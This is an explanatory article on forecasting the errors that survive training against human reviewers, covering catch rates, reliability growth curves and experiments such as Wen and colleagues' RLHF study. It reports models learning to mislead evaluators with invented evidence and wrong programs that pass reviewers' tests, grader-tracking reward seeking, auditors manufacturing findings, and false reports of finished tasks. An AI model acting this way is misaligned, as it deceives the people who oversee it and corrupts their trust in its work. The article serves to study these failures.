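# Forecasting the errors that remain in AI models trained against human reviewers

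## What remains after reviewers' corrections, and why it must be forecast

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely partly on human reviewers to find a model's mistakes. Reviewers mark mistakes in the model's outputs or pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model on their verdicts. Over repeated rounds, the mistakes that reviewers notice become rarer. Mistakes that nobody notices give the developer nothing to correct, so they may survive every round and eventually make up most of what is left. Forecasting them means estimating how many remain and how often users will run into them. Much of the method comes from software reliability engineering, in which engineers predict a program's future failures from the faults testers have already found.

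OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests new models on ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for factual errors. Scores improved with each release in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, gives a factual error rate for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that is roughly 60% lower again. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of how it tested the model, reports "substantially fewer" factual errors than Sol and fewer repeats of the mistakes that users had flagged.

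The models may make fewer errors overall, or only fewer of the kind people notice, since a conversation enters the collection only when a user has spotted a mistake in it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that users easily catch obvious fabrications but miss plausible false citations and confidently wrong answers.

OpenAI's August report has some evidence against the gloomiest reading, that training removes only the errors users notice. The company tested its models on conversations users had flagged and on two sets of prompts not chosen by user flags: one typical of fact-heavy conversations, the other made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rate fell by roughly 60% on all three sets. A smaller model, Luna, improved by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other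 two sets. If training had removed only what users notice, the flagged conversations should have improved most, but they didn't for either model. This evidence isn't conclusive. An AI model with web access did the grading, so the results for all three sets leave out errors that both the users and the grader missed. Successive releases also differ in much more than the feedback that went into them.

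These tests also don't measure the error rate in everyday use, as OpenAI itself cautions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate OpenAI published for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told her that the system card offers "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the rate's margin of error, let alone base a forecast on the rate.

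### How human judgements enter training

The simplest method is direct correction, in which a person rewrites a faulty answer and the developer trains the model to produce the corrected version. Rating an answer takes less effort. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how people the company calls AI trainers rate different ChatGPT responses against each other. Some developers still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs that paid workers do to improve the company's models.

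People cannot rate every output that a long training run generates, so developers usually train a second model to do it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The developer samples outputs from the original model and collects human feedback on them. A person H gives feedback y = f(H, x, ε) on an output x, where ε is random noise. The developer then trains a *reward model* r̂ to predict y, so that it can score outputs no person has read. Next, the developer adjusts the original model to maximise the average of r̂(x), often with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, and repeats the cycle.

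Whether x is correct affects this procedure only through H. If H can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, r̂ is not trained to score them differently. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from there the viewers couldn't tell that it wasn't reaching for the object.

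Direct correction, ratings and reward models are forms of *training against detection*, which rewards outputs that reviewers accept and penalises or corrects outputs in which they find errors. A *round* is one cycle of review followed by training on what the review found.

### Errors, catch rates and what users meet

An *error* is an output that is wrong by the task's standard, so a summary that reverses a court's ruling is an error even if every reader accepts it. The *catch rate* is the probability that a reviewer who is shown an error marks it as one. *Residual errors* are the errors the model still makes after a given round of training. *Hidden errors* are the residual errors that the reviewers whose verdicts are used in training would accept as correct. Whether an error is hidden depends on who those reviewers are, since a pharmacist may immediately spot a wrong dose that a general reader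 would miss. It is also a matter of degree, since an error that reviewers catch one time in twenty will usually pass as correct.

Leaving false alarms aside, the number of errors that reviewers mark is a product:

errors marked per thousand outputs = errors per thousand outputs × average catch rate

Suppose reviewers mark 40 errors per thousand outputs in the first round and 10 in the fourth. If they catch 80% of errors throughout, the model has gone from 50 errors per thousand to 12.5. But if their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 20%, the model still makes 50 errors per thousand, and the reviewers are just missing more of them. The developer can't tell which has happened from the number of marked errors alone, because that number depends on both the model's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate, and the developer knows neither.

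Later checks have found some of the errors that reviewers missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran an AI critic, a model trained to point out flaws, over a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second group of reviewers rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

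The 24% and 6% figures have different bases. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out, so it doesn't estimate the share of bad answers in the training data. The gap between the two figures reflects both which answers the critic chose and how much it helped reviewers. Because the critic sometimes invented bugs, some reviewers may also have been persuaded of problems that weren't there. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors in answers that OpenAI's own review had passed as perfect, and reviewers taking a second look without its help would have found few of them.

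A developer also has to decide whether to count error types or how often users meet errors. An *error type* is a group of errors with the same cause or form, counted as one item. The number of types and the rate at which users meet errors can change almost independently. For example, a model might have one error type that appears in 1 of every 200 conversations and ninety-nine others that each appear in 1 of every million. Repairing the common type would remove 1% of the types but about 98% of the errors that users meet. Repairing the other ninety-nine would reduce the number of types far more, but users would hardly notice the difference.

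The rate depends on who is using the model. A model that is weak on inheritance tax will make more errors for an estate lawyer than for a student. Software engineers use the term *operational profile* for a description of how often each kind of task occurs in real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to language models because the same software can be much more reliable under one pattern of use than under another. The paper also distinguishes systems that run continuously from systems that act only on demand, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. A chatbot answering separate questions is closer to the second kind, so its *exposure*, the amount of use or review in which errors had a chance to show, is more naturally measured in outputs than in hours.

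### The claim that approval concentrates hidden errors

There is an old worry that models trained on human approval will learn to produce work that merely looks good. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* pointed out that this may happen because people judge very difficult work poorly, since hardly anyone finds all the bugs in a large program or all the false statements in a long essay. In its 2024 post on GPT-4's mistakes, OpenAI added that ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as it becomes more accurate.

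Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the claim most directly in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They examine the plan to let AI agents do much of the research on keeping later AI systems safe. They argue that because developers optimise these agents for human approval, the agents' "mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch."

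Training on human feedback makes work appear correct to human judges, but on some tasks approval is a poor guide to correctness. Any errors that remain after such training will therefore resemble the ones people don't spot. Bowkis and colleagues add that the same pressure could make errors harder and harder to spot over time, which requires a stronger assumption. If training only removes the errors reviewers notice, the remaining errors will be mostly hidden ones. For errors to keep getting harder to spot, training may also have to replace the errors it removes with new, less visible ones. Another round of training still does some good if it only removes noticed errors, but if it also introduces less visible ones, it may do harm that no reviewer can see.

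They have further reasons to expect that reviewers will find errors in AI-written research harder to spot than errors in human research, and several of these also bear on forecasting:

- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make. An agent might give a test for deceptive behaviour a file name that tells the model under test what is going on. A catch rate that a developer measured on human-style mistakes may not hold for mistakes like this.
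- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors tend to come together, and agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.
- Agents produce a great deal of work, and reviewers in a hurry miss more.
- Some arguments may be beyond what any human reviewer can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues restrict the claim to what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for a good result and on which "human judgement is systematically flawed". Judging what a set of experiments implies about a future model is one such task. Writing code for an experiment is not, because experts can check whether the code works. Nor is recognising a bus in a photograph, which is hard to define but easy to judge. Because the flaws are systematic, a developer cannot remove them by hiring more reviewers and pooling their verdicts, which reduces random errors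 but not mistakes that all the reviewers share. OpenAI's August figures concern facts that a grader can look up on the web, so they do little to confirm or refute the claim about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

The paper also argues for its claim without measuring it. It cites many errors in the work of current models, including persuasive but false mathematical proofs and reports that unfinished tasks were done, and concedes that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Testing the claim would require comparing a model's errors before and after training on approval, and none of these examples does that. The paper leaves measurement to later work and suggests ways to do it, such as giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge reliably. It also doesn't rule out that training on easy cases improves results on hard ones, which it treats as unproven but one of the two leading hopes.

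### Forecasting from the faults already found

Software engineers face a related question when they decide whether a program is ready to ship. A *reliability growth model* is a curve that they fit to the faults found during testing and extend to forecast those still to come. Testers log each fault together with the amount of testing done so far, and programmers repair it. New faults usually turn up more slowly as testing goes on, so the engineers fit a curve that flattens out. The height at which it flattens is the estimate of the total number of faults, and subtracting those already found gives the number remaining. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) counts more than a hundred such models and notes that they typically assume that defects are finite in number and that the program's reliability only grows.

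Developers of language models have produced records of roughly this kind. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), teams spent several months trying to get each new version to break the rules. Over several rounds, successful prompts against the seven-billion-parameter version fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. On average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in one exercise failed on the next candidate model.

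An engineer would recognise most of this, including the log of findings, the measure of exposure in person-hours, and the rate that falls as the work goes on. The habit of weighting failures by real use also carries over, but the assumptions about repair carry over less well. A programmer who fixes a bug normally removes it, whereas about a tenth of the Llama 2 prompts still worked on the next version. Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to touch, and a statistical model that assumes steady improvement cannot represent a program that gets worse. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* treats software that changes daily or weekly as a difficulty for these methods, and a newly retrained AI model presents much the same difficulty.

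The most serious difference is in the catch rate. Training a model against detection may make its remaining errors look more like correct answers, whereas repairing a crash in a spreadsheet program doesn't make the remaining bugs look more like correct arithmetic. In that case, reviewers' findings will level off just as smoothly whether the errors run out or reviewers stop recognising the ones that are left. A curve fitted to those findings may predict quite well what the same reviewers will find next month and still be badly wrong about how many errors the model makes.

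Before fitting a curve, a developer has to test whether the remaining errors have become harder to notice, because the answer determines how the curve can be interpreted. It also has to keep a record that ties each finding to the model version and the exposure behind it. The fitted curve covers errors that reviewers can see, so the developer needs a separate estimate of what they miss. It then needs to audit accepted outputs with an *independent check*, an error-finding method whose results have never been used to train or select the model. With those results, it can decide whether another round of findings, or another clean review, would still change its estimate.

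## How training changes which errors remain

Training on reviewers' verdicts can change a model's remaining errors in three main ways:

- *Selective removal* makes the errors that reviewers notice rarer and leaves the others alone. The total error rate falls, and hidden errors fall more slowly. The catch rate falls too, because most of the errors left are ones that reviewers are bad at spotting.
- *Substitution* replaces some of the noticed errors with errors that reviewers don't notice. For example, a model penalised for inventing citations might start citing real papers that don't support its claims. The total error rate falls less than under selective removal, and the hidden error rate may even rise. The catch rate usually ends up lower still.
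- *Transfer* makes unnoticed errors rarer as well. A model corrected for inventing court cases might also stop inventing clinical trials, which its reviewers would never have looked up. Total errors and hidden errors both fall, and the catch rate holds up better.

More than one of these can happen in the same round.

### The basic formula

Suppose an error type starts at a rate of e per thousand outputs, reviewers catch it with probability d, and training removes a share r of the errors they catch. One round removes a fraction rd of the type's errors and leaves 1 − rd. After k rounds the rate is

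e(1 − rd)ᵏ

Summing over all error types gives the total error rate. The share r is usually below 1. About 90% of the prompts that had broken one version of Llama 2 did not break the next, so r was roughly 0.9 for those prompts.

The formula covers only selective removal. It assumes that d and r are constant and that reviewers see enough outputs for every error type to turn up. Under those assumptions, any type with a catch rate above zero eventually disappears, but some types take much longer than others. With r = 1, a type that reviewers catch 80% of the time loses four fifths of its errors in one round. A type caught 10% of the time takes between six and seven rounds to halve, and one caught 1% of the time takes about 69, so a handful of rounds will barely reduce it.

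### Eighty easy errors and twenty hard ones

In this example, a model makes 100 errors per thousand outputs. Eighty are easy errors, with a catch rate of 80%, and twenty are hard errors, with a catch rate of 10%. Training removes every error that reviewers catch, so r = 1. The table shows selective removal over three rounds, with all counts per thousand outputs.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors | Reviewers' findings | Catch rate |
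|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| After round 1 | 16 | 18 | 34 | 14.6 | 43% |
| After round 2 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 4.2 | 22% |
| After round 3 | 0.64 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 2.0 | 13% |

Reviewers' findings fall by 97%, while true errors fall by 85%. That is still a large improvement, but anyone who used the findings to estimate the error rate would expect about 3 errors per thousand outputs when there are 15, almost all of them hard errors.

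With substitution, some of the easy errors that training removes come back as hard ones. If a tenth do, the first round removes 64 easy errors and creates 6.4 hard ones. Reviewers catch two of the original 20 hard errors in that round, so the number of hard errors rises from 20 to 24.4. It falls in later rounds because there are fewer easy errors to convert, but it ends at about 21, still above the original 20.

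To model transfer, suppose instead that each round cuts the hard errors by 40% on top of those that reviewers catch. The number of hard errors then falls by 46% a round, and about 3 remain.

| | Selective removal | With substitution | With transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings before training | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Findings after round 1 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 13.9 |
| Findings after round 2 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
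| Findings after round 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Hard errors after round 3 | 14.6 | 21.2 | 3.1 |
| All errors after round 3 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 3.8 |
| Hidden errors after round 3 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Catch rate after round 3 | 13% | 12% | 22% |

There were 34 hidden errors at the start, 18 hard and 16 easy, because reviewers also miss a fifth of the easy errors. Removing easy errors therefore removes some hidden ones, so hidden errors fall even with substitution, although hard errors rise. The hidden error rate would rise in the first round only if more than about a quarter of the removed easy errors came back as hard ones.

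The three cases look much the same to the reviewers. The number of errors they find falls by 96% to 99%, and a growth curve fitted to any of the three records would flatten out. A team that checks 1,000 outputs after the third round and finds one error can't tell which case it is in, because that result would be unsurprising in all three.

Checking far more outputs would measure the rate of found errors more precisely but wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer doesn't know how many hard errors the model started with. Suppose it had started with 200 hard errors and a catch rate of 1% for them, instead of 20 and 10%. The reviewers would still have found 66 errors in the first review. Under selective removal, they would have found about 2.5 after the third round, which is between the table's figures for selective removal and substitution. But the model would be making about 195 errors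 per thousand outputs.

Even if the developer could measure the catch rate, it wouldn't clearly distinguish the cases either. It ends at 13% with selective removal and 12% with substitution. With transfer it still falls from 66% to 22%, although the model ends up making fewer than 4 errors per thousand outputs. A falling catch rate means that reviewers' findings have become a worse guide to the error rate, but it doesn't show that training has done harm.

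### Why the catch rate falls

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of change. It separates the effect of selection, in which some members of a population leave more descendants than others, from changes that happen in transmission from parent to offspring. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) writes the effect of selection on the average value of a trait as Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness w and the trait z.

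The population here is the model's errors, the trait is how easily reviewers catch each one, and fitness is an error's chance of surviving a round, relative to the average. For selective removal, the covariance works out as

fall in catch rate in one round = r × Var(d) ÷ (1 − r × average d)

In the example, the variance of d is 0.0784 and the average is 0.66, so the first round lowers the catch rate by 0.0784 ÷ (1 − 0.66), or 23 percentage points, from 66% to 43% as in the first table. Substitution would appear in the other term of the Price equation, because it changes errors' catch rates from one version of the model to the next.

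If reviewers caught every type of error equally often, the variance in catch rates across types would be zero, and selective removal wouldn't change the overall catch rate. Reviewers who miss half the errors of every type are therefore less of a problem for forecasting than reviewers who catch nearly all errors of one type and hardly any of another.

*Value Dynamics* uses the same equation to study how a model's expressed values change when a judge repeatedly selects among its answers. Two first-round measurements predict where a value ends up: how much the candidate answers vary, and how strongly the judge's preferences correlate with the value. A developer could in principle forecast hidden errors this way, but only if it could recognise them well enough to measure how they correlate with the judge's preferences.

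### The case for concentration

The main argument that hidden errors will come to dominate is that training can't penalise errors that don't affect its signal. More effort by reviewers may not help much. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward, can make hidden errors more common. It rewards whatever reviewers accept, including the errors they miss. Whether an error spreads depends on how often reviewers approve it compared with the correct answer. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 20% of the time. Reviewers accept the wrong answer 90% of the time because it sounds confident, but accept the right one only 80% of the time because it expresses some doubt. If each round of training changes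 the frequency of the two answers in proportion to their approval, the wrong answer's share rises to about 26% after three rounds. The basic formula can't produce this result because no error type can grow under it.

Whether substitution happens on a large scale depends on what else reinforcement learning favours. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that measures the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward for its own sake.

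An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. The AI model being trained can handle each task either with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about what will earn reward. Which approach wins depends on how much better one does at the start (the skill gap), how fast each improves with practice, and how much practice on one task helps with others. If reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, it eventually takes over as the number of tasks grows. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously, since the toy model leaves out a lot, including any way for progress with one approach to help the other.

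This is relevant to substitution because the strategy of writing what the reviewer will accept works on every task with a reviewer. A model that had learned this strategy would fix the mistakes reviewers can see, but where they can't see mistakes, the strategy wouldn't favor a correct answer over a convincing one.

But under this theory, a good strategy can spread too. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably also generalises well, and arithmetic isn't reward-seeking. Checking a claim before making it is also useful on many tasks. Where reviewers judge well, a careful model and a model that aims to please them get much the same reward. The two differ on outputs that reviewers misjudge, where the extra care gets no extra reward.

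Some evidence suggests that models learn to track their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that its grader rewards a certain coding style while its users or developers prefer the opposite, and the other copy read the reverse. The difference in how often the copies use the style shows whose preference the model follows. They applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more than early ones, while the gaps stayed close to zero when the test compared other authorities with each other.

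The same held for honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded heavily influenced whether the late version kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early version. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against misbehaviour may only teach it what the grader currently rewards.

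Still, the experiment didn't count hidden errors, and a model that follows its grader's preferences doesn't necessarily make more of them. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) gives a clearer example of substitution. Rosu and Wang trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two simple rewards, one for how concerning the findings looked and one based on behaviours they had planted in the target. These rewards taught the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same target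 worked better, but they also had to include targets with nothing wrong with them to keep false alarms rare. So the amount of substitution depends partly on how the developer collects and uses verdicts.

### The case for transfer

Training against errors that are easy to catch may transfer to errors that are hard to catch, because the two may share a cause. If a model doesn't know the correct dose of a drug, it may give a wildly wrong figure in one answer and a slightly wrong one in another. Reviewers notice only the first, but training that supplied the missing knowledge would fix both. Carelessness could also cause both kinds of error. A model that has learned to check its sums because reviewers caught glaring mistakes may also check sums where nobody would have caught a mistake.

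OpenAI has the best evidence that training a model to behave well in some situations improves its behavior in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness about uncertainty. They compared it with a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The changed model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations it hadn't trained on, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on three. In another version, the new data covered only health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks.

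This shows transfer to errors that training didn't target, which isn't quite the same as transfer to errors that reviewers can't see. The graders in those 53 evaluations could recognise the errors they were counting. The training data also included written criteria for what a good response should do and which failures to avoid, and these provide more information than a reviewer's approval.

The shared causes may also be fairly weak. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores across OpenAI models and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between alignment evaluations. Factual accuracy was an exception, correlating at 0.93 with their measure of how open a model is about its reasoning and uncertainty. However, newer models tend to do better on both, and this alone could account for much of the correlation.

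Other developers may not get the same results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

How much transfer to expect also depends on which cause the errors share. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked changes inside several models during training and found that they were small, gradual and concentrated in formatting features late in the model's processing. Adjusting those features directly recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly draws out what a model already has. If so, it could make a model more careful, or more willing to admit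 that it doesn't know a dose, but is unlikely to teach the model the dose. Direct correction, where a person writes the right figure into the answer, is more likely to teach it that.

Carelessness may not be a single habit. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to apply different strategies it met in its original training data to different problems. A model might therefore learn to work carefully on the kinds of problem where reviewers catch sloppiness and keep guessing on the others. The errors that are easy to catch would then disappear and the hard ones would remain, even though carelessness originally caused both.

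Bowkis and colleagues think the usual evidence for transfer from easily judged tasks to hard-to-judge ones is weak. Models do well at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, but people can judge writing reliably, so this skill could come from direct feedback on similar work. They also point out that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task without a way to evaluate work on it.

OpenAI's August figures avoid this difficulty for facts that a grader can look up. The gains on unflagged prompts were at least as large as those on flagged ones, which is roughly what we would expect if training transfers.

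### When substitution and transfer both happen

The arguments for concentration and transfer can both be right about the same model, and then the outcome depends on how large each effect is. Let s be the share of removed easy errors that come back as hard ones, and t the further cut that transfer makes in the hard errors each round. With the example's catch rate of 10% for hard errors and r = 1, the number after each round is

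hard errors after = 0.9 × (1 − t) × hard errors before + s × easy errors removed

With s = 0.1 and t = 0.4, the hard errors fall from 20 to 17.2, then 10.6, then about 6, because transfer removes considerably more of them than substitution adds. But if t is below about 0.24, hard errors increase in the first round, when there are many easy errors to convert.

The experiments so far don't provide values for s or t. OpenAI's 9.1-point average can't be used as t, because it combines scores from many tests, none of which counts the errors that reviewers would accept during training. To estimate s and t, a developer needs to count hard errors before and after training, using someone or something that can recognise them. Researchers can do this in experiments on misleading outputs, where they know the right answers but the evaluators don't.

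## Testing whether a model's errors have become harder to notice

A developer can test whether a model's errors have become harder to notice by showing reviewers wrong outputs from before and after training and comparing how often they catch the errors. The tasks need known answers, so that the developer can tell which outputs are wrong without relying on the reviewers. The reviewers shouldn't see those answers. They also shouldn't know which version of the model wrote each output, because people who expect the newer version to be better may read its outputs less critically.

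### Why approval isn't enough

Many evaluations only ask whether people prefer the trained model's outputs. The share of outputs that reviewers approve depends on three things:

share approved = accuracy × share of right outputs accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong outputs accepted

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and reviewers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If training raises accuracy to 75% and changes nothing else, the approval rate rises to 70%. It also rises to 70% if accuracy stays at 50% but training makes wrong answers more convincing, so that reviewers approve 60% of them. Distinguishing between these two cases requires knowing which answers are correct.

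In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), fifteen participants compared a trained model's answers to medical exam questions with those of the untrained version. Across 150 comparisons, they mostly preferred the trained model, which the paper presents as evidence that the trained model's explanations are more trustworthy. But the participants judged format and how clear and faithful the reasoning seemed, so a model that had only become more persuasive might have done just as well.

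Preferences may also be less stable than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and people didn't notice 91% of the swaps. A developer who asks reviewers whether an output is correct can at least check their verdicts.

Reviewers should judge correct outputs as well as wrong ones, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *EduPanel* (2026) included both in a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Experts rated how much they agreed with the system's scores, some of which contained planted errors. They agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

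### Why both versions' errors should come from the same questions

When training selectively removes the errors that reviewers notice, the catch rate falls even if none of the remaining errors has become more convincing. To find out whether the wrong answers themselves have changed, the developer has to compare the two versions of the model on questions that both got wrong.

The earlier example of eighty easy errors and twenty hard ones shows the difference. The table gives the catch rates before training and after one round. Each error belongs to one question, and an easy error that comes back as a hard one stays on the same question.

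| | All errors, before | All errors, after | Shared questions, before | Shared questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective removal | 66% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| With substitution | 66% | 38% | 49% | 38% |
| With transfer | 66% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The catch rate on all errors falls in every row, but on shared questions it falls only with substitution. Comparing catch rates on shared questions can therefore detect substitution, which reviewers' findings alone could not reveal. This comparison doesn't distinguish selective removal from transfer, but the developer knows the answers, so it can tell the two apart by counting the hard errors.

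A developer needs both comparisons. It needs the catch rate on all errors to convert reviewers' findings into an estimate of the error rate, and the catch rate on shared questions helps explain why the overall catch rate changed. The comparison on shared questions leaves out questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, so the developer should count those separately.

The test also needs new verdicts on the older version's outputs, because reusing the verdicts from the training round would bias the result. Training removed errors because reviewers caught them, so the surviving errors are mostly ones that reviewers happened to miss that time. In the example, where training removes every error that reviewers catch, the recorded catch rate on the surviving errors would be zero. If a new review caught any errors at all, it would then seem that errors had become easier to notice.

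*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions matters when one AI model checks another's answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a verifier based on Anthropic's Haiku model rarely accepted false answers unchanged. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted false answers at least as often as true ones, though another pair of models did better. If human reviewers are even roughly as sensitive to difficulty, a change in which questions the model gets wrong could easily have a larger effect on how often they miss errors than a change in how it writes.

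Larger errors are also easier to notice. The experts in *EduPanel* detected 29% of planted errors that were two points off the right score, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If a model's mistakes become smaller, its catch rate will therefore fall even though its users are better off. To account for this, the developer should compare catch rates among errors of similar size.

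### The main experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a test very close to this design. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure with a reward model described earlier. They used two kinds of task:

- QuALITY is a reading comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
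- APPS is a set of programming problems. The model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program on them. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that come with the problem, 34 on average.

The researchers hired 35 evaluators for QuALITY, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 students with Python experience for APPS. They chose these evaluators after a training phase, dropping candidates who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

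The "before" models were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, each already trained to imitate example answers. The "after" models were the same models after reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of QuALITY answers and arguments, and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

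The researchers chose 250 questions for each setting. Both versions got 100 of these right and another 100 wrong. The versions differed on the other 50, and the researchers weighted the results to reflect the full set. They measured how often evaluators accepted wrong answers only on the questions that both versions got wrong. An evaluator accepted an answer by giving it more than a 50% chance of being right, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

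| | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' verdicts that were mistaken | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%. Wen and colleagues show that the model's accuracy hardly changed, and that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

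These figures also allow a rough estimate of the change in how often evaluators accepted right answers. If a model is right about half the time, this is the change in approval minus the change in mistaken verdicts, which gives a fall of about 10 points with the task-specific reward and a rise of about 2 points with the general one. Nearly all the extra approval under the general reward therefore went to wrong answers, while under the task-specific reward evaluators also became worse at recognising right answers.

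Wen and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained version, so the extra mistakes didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators hadn't stopped trying either, since those working on QuALITY used the full three minutes for both versions and those working on APPS spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

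The wrong answers had changed in ways that look like substitution. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version produced plausible statistics and arguments that didn't contradict themselves. Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained version could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained version's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained version's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's, but only the trained version's program passed every test the evaluator tried.

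The researchers also trained models with rewards based on the correct answers and had people evaluate the responses to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make errors as convincing when the reward depends on correctness.

Other researchers took the result as evidence about ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, cites it as a compelling example of how training on human preferences can push a model into a persuasive but unfaithful style.

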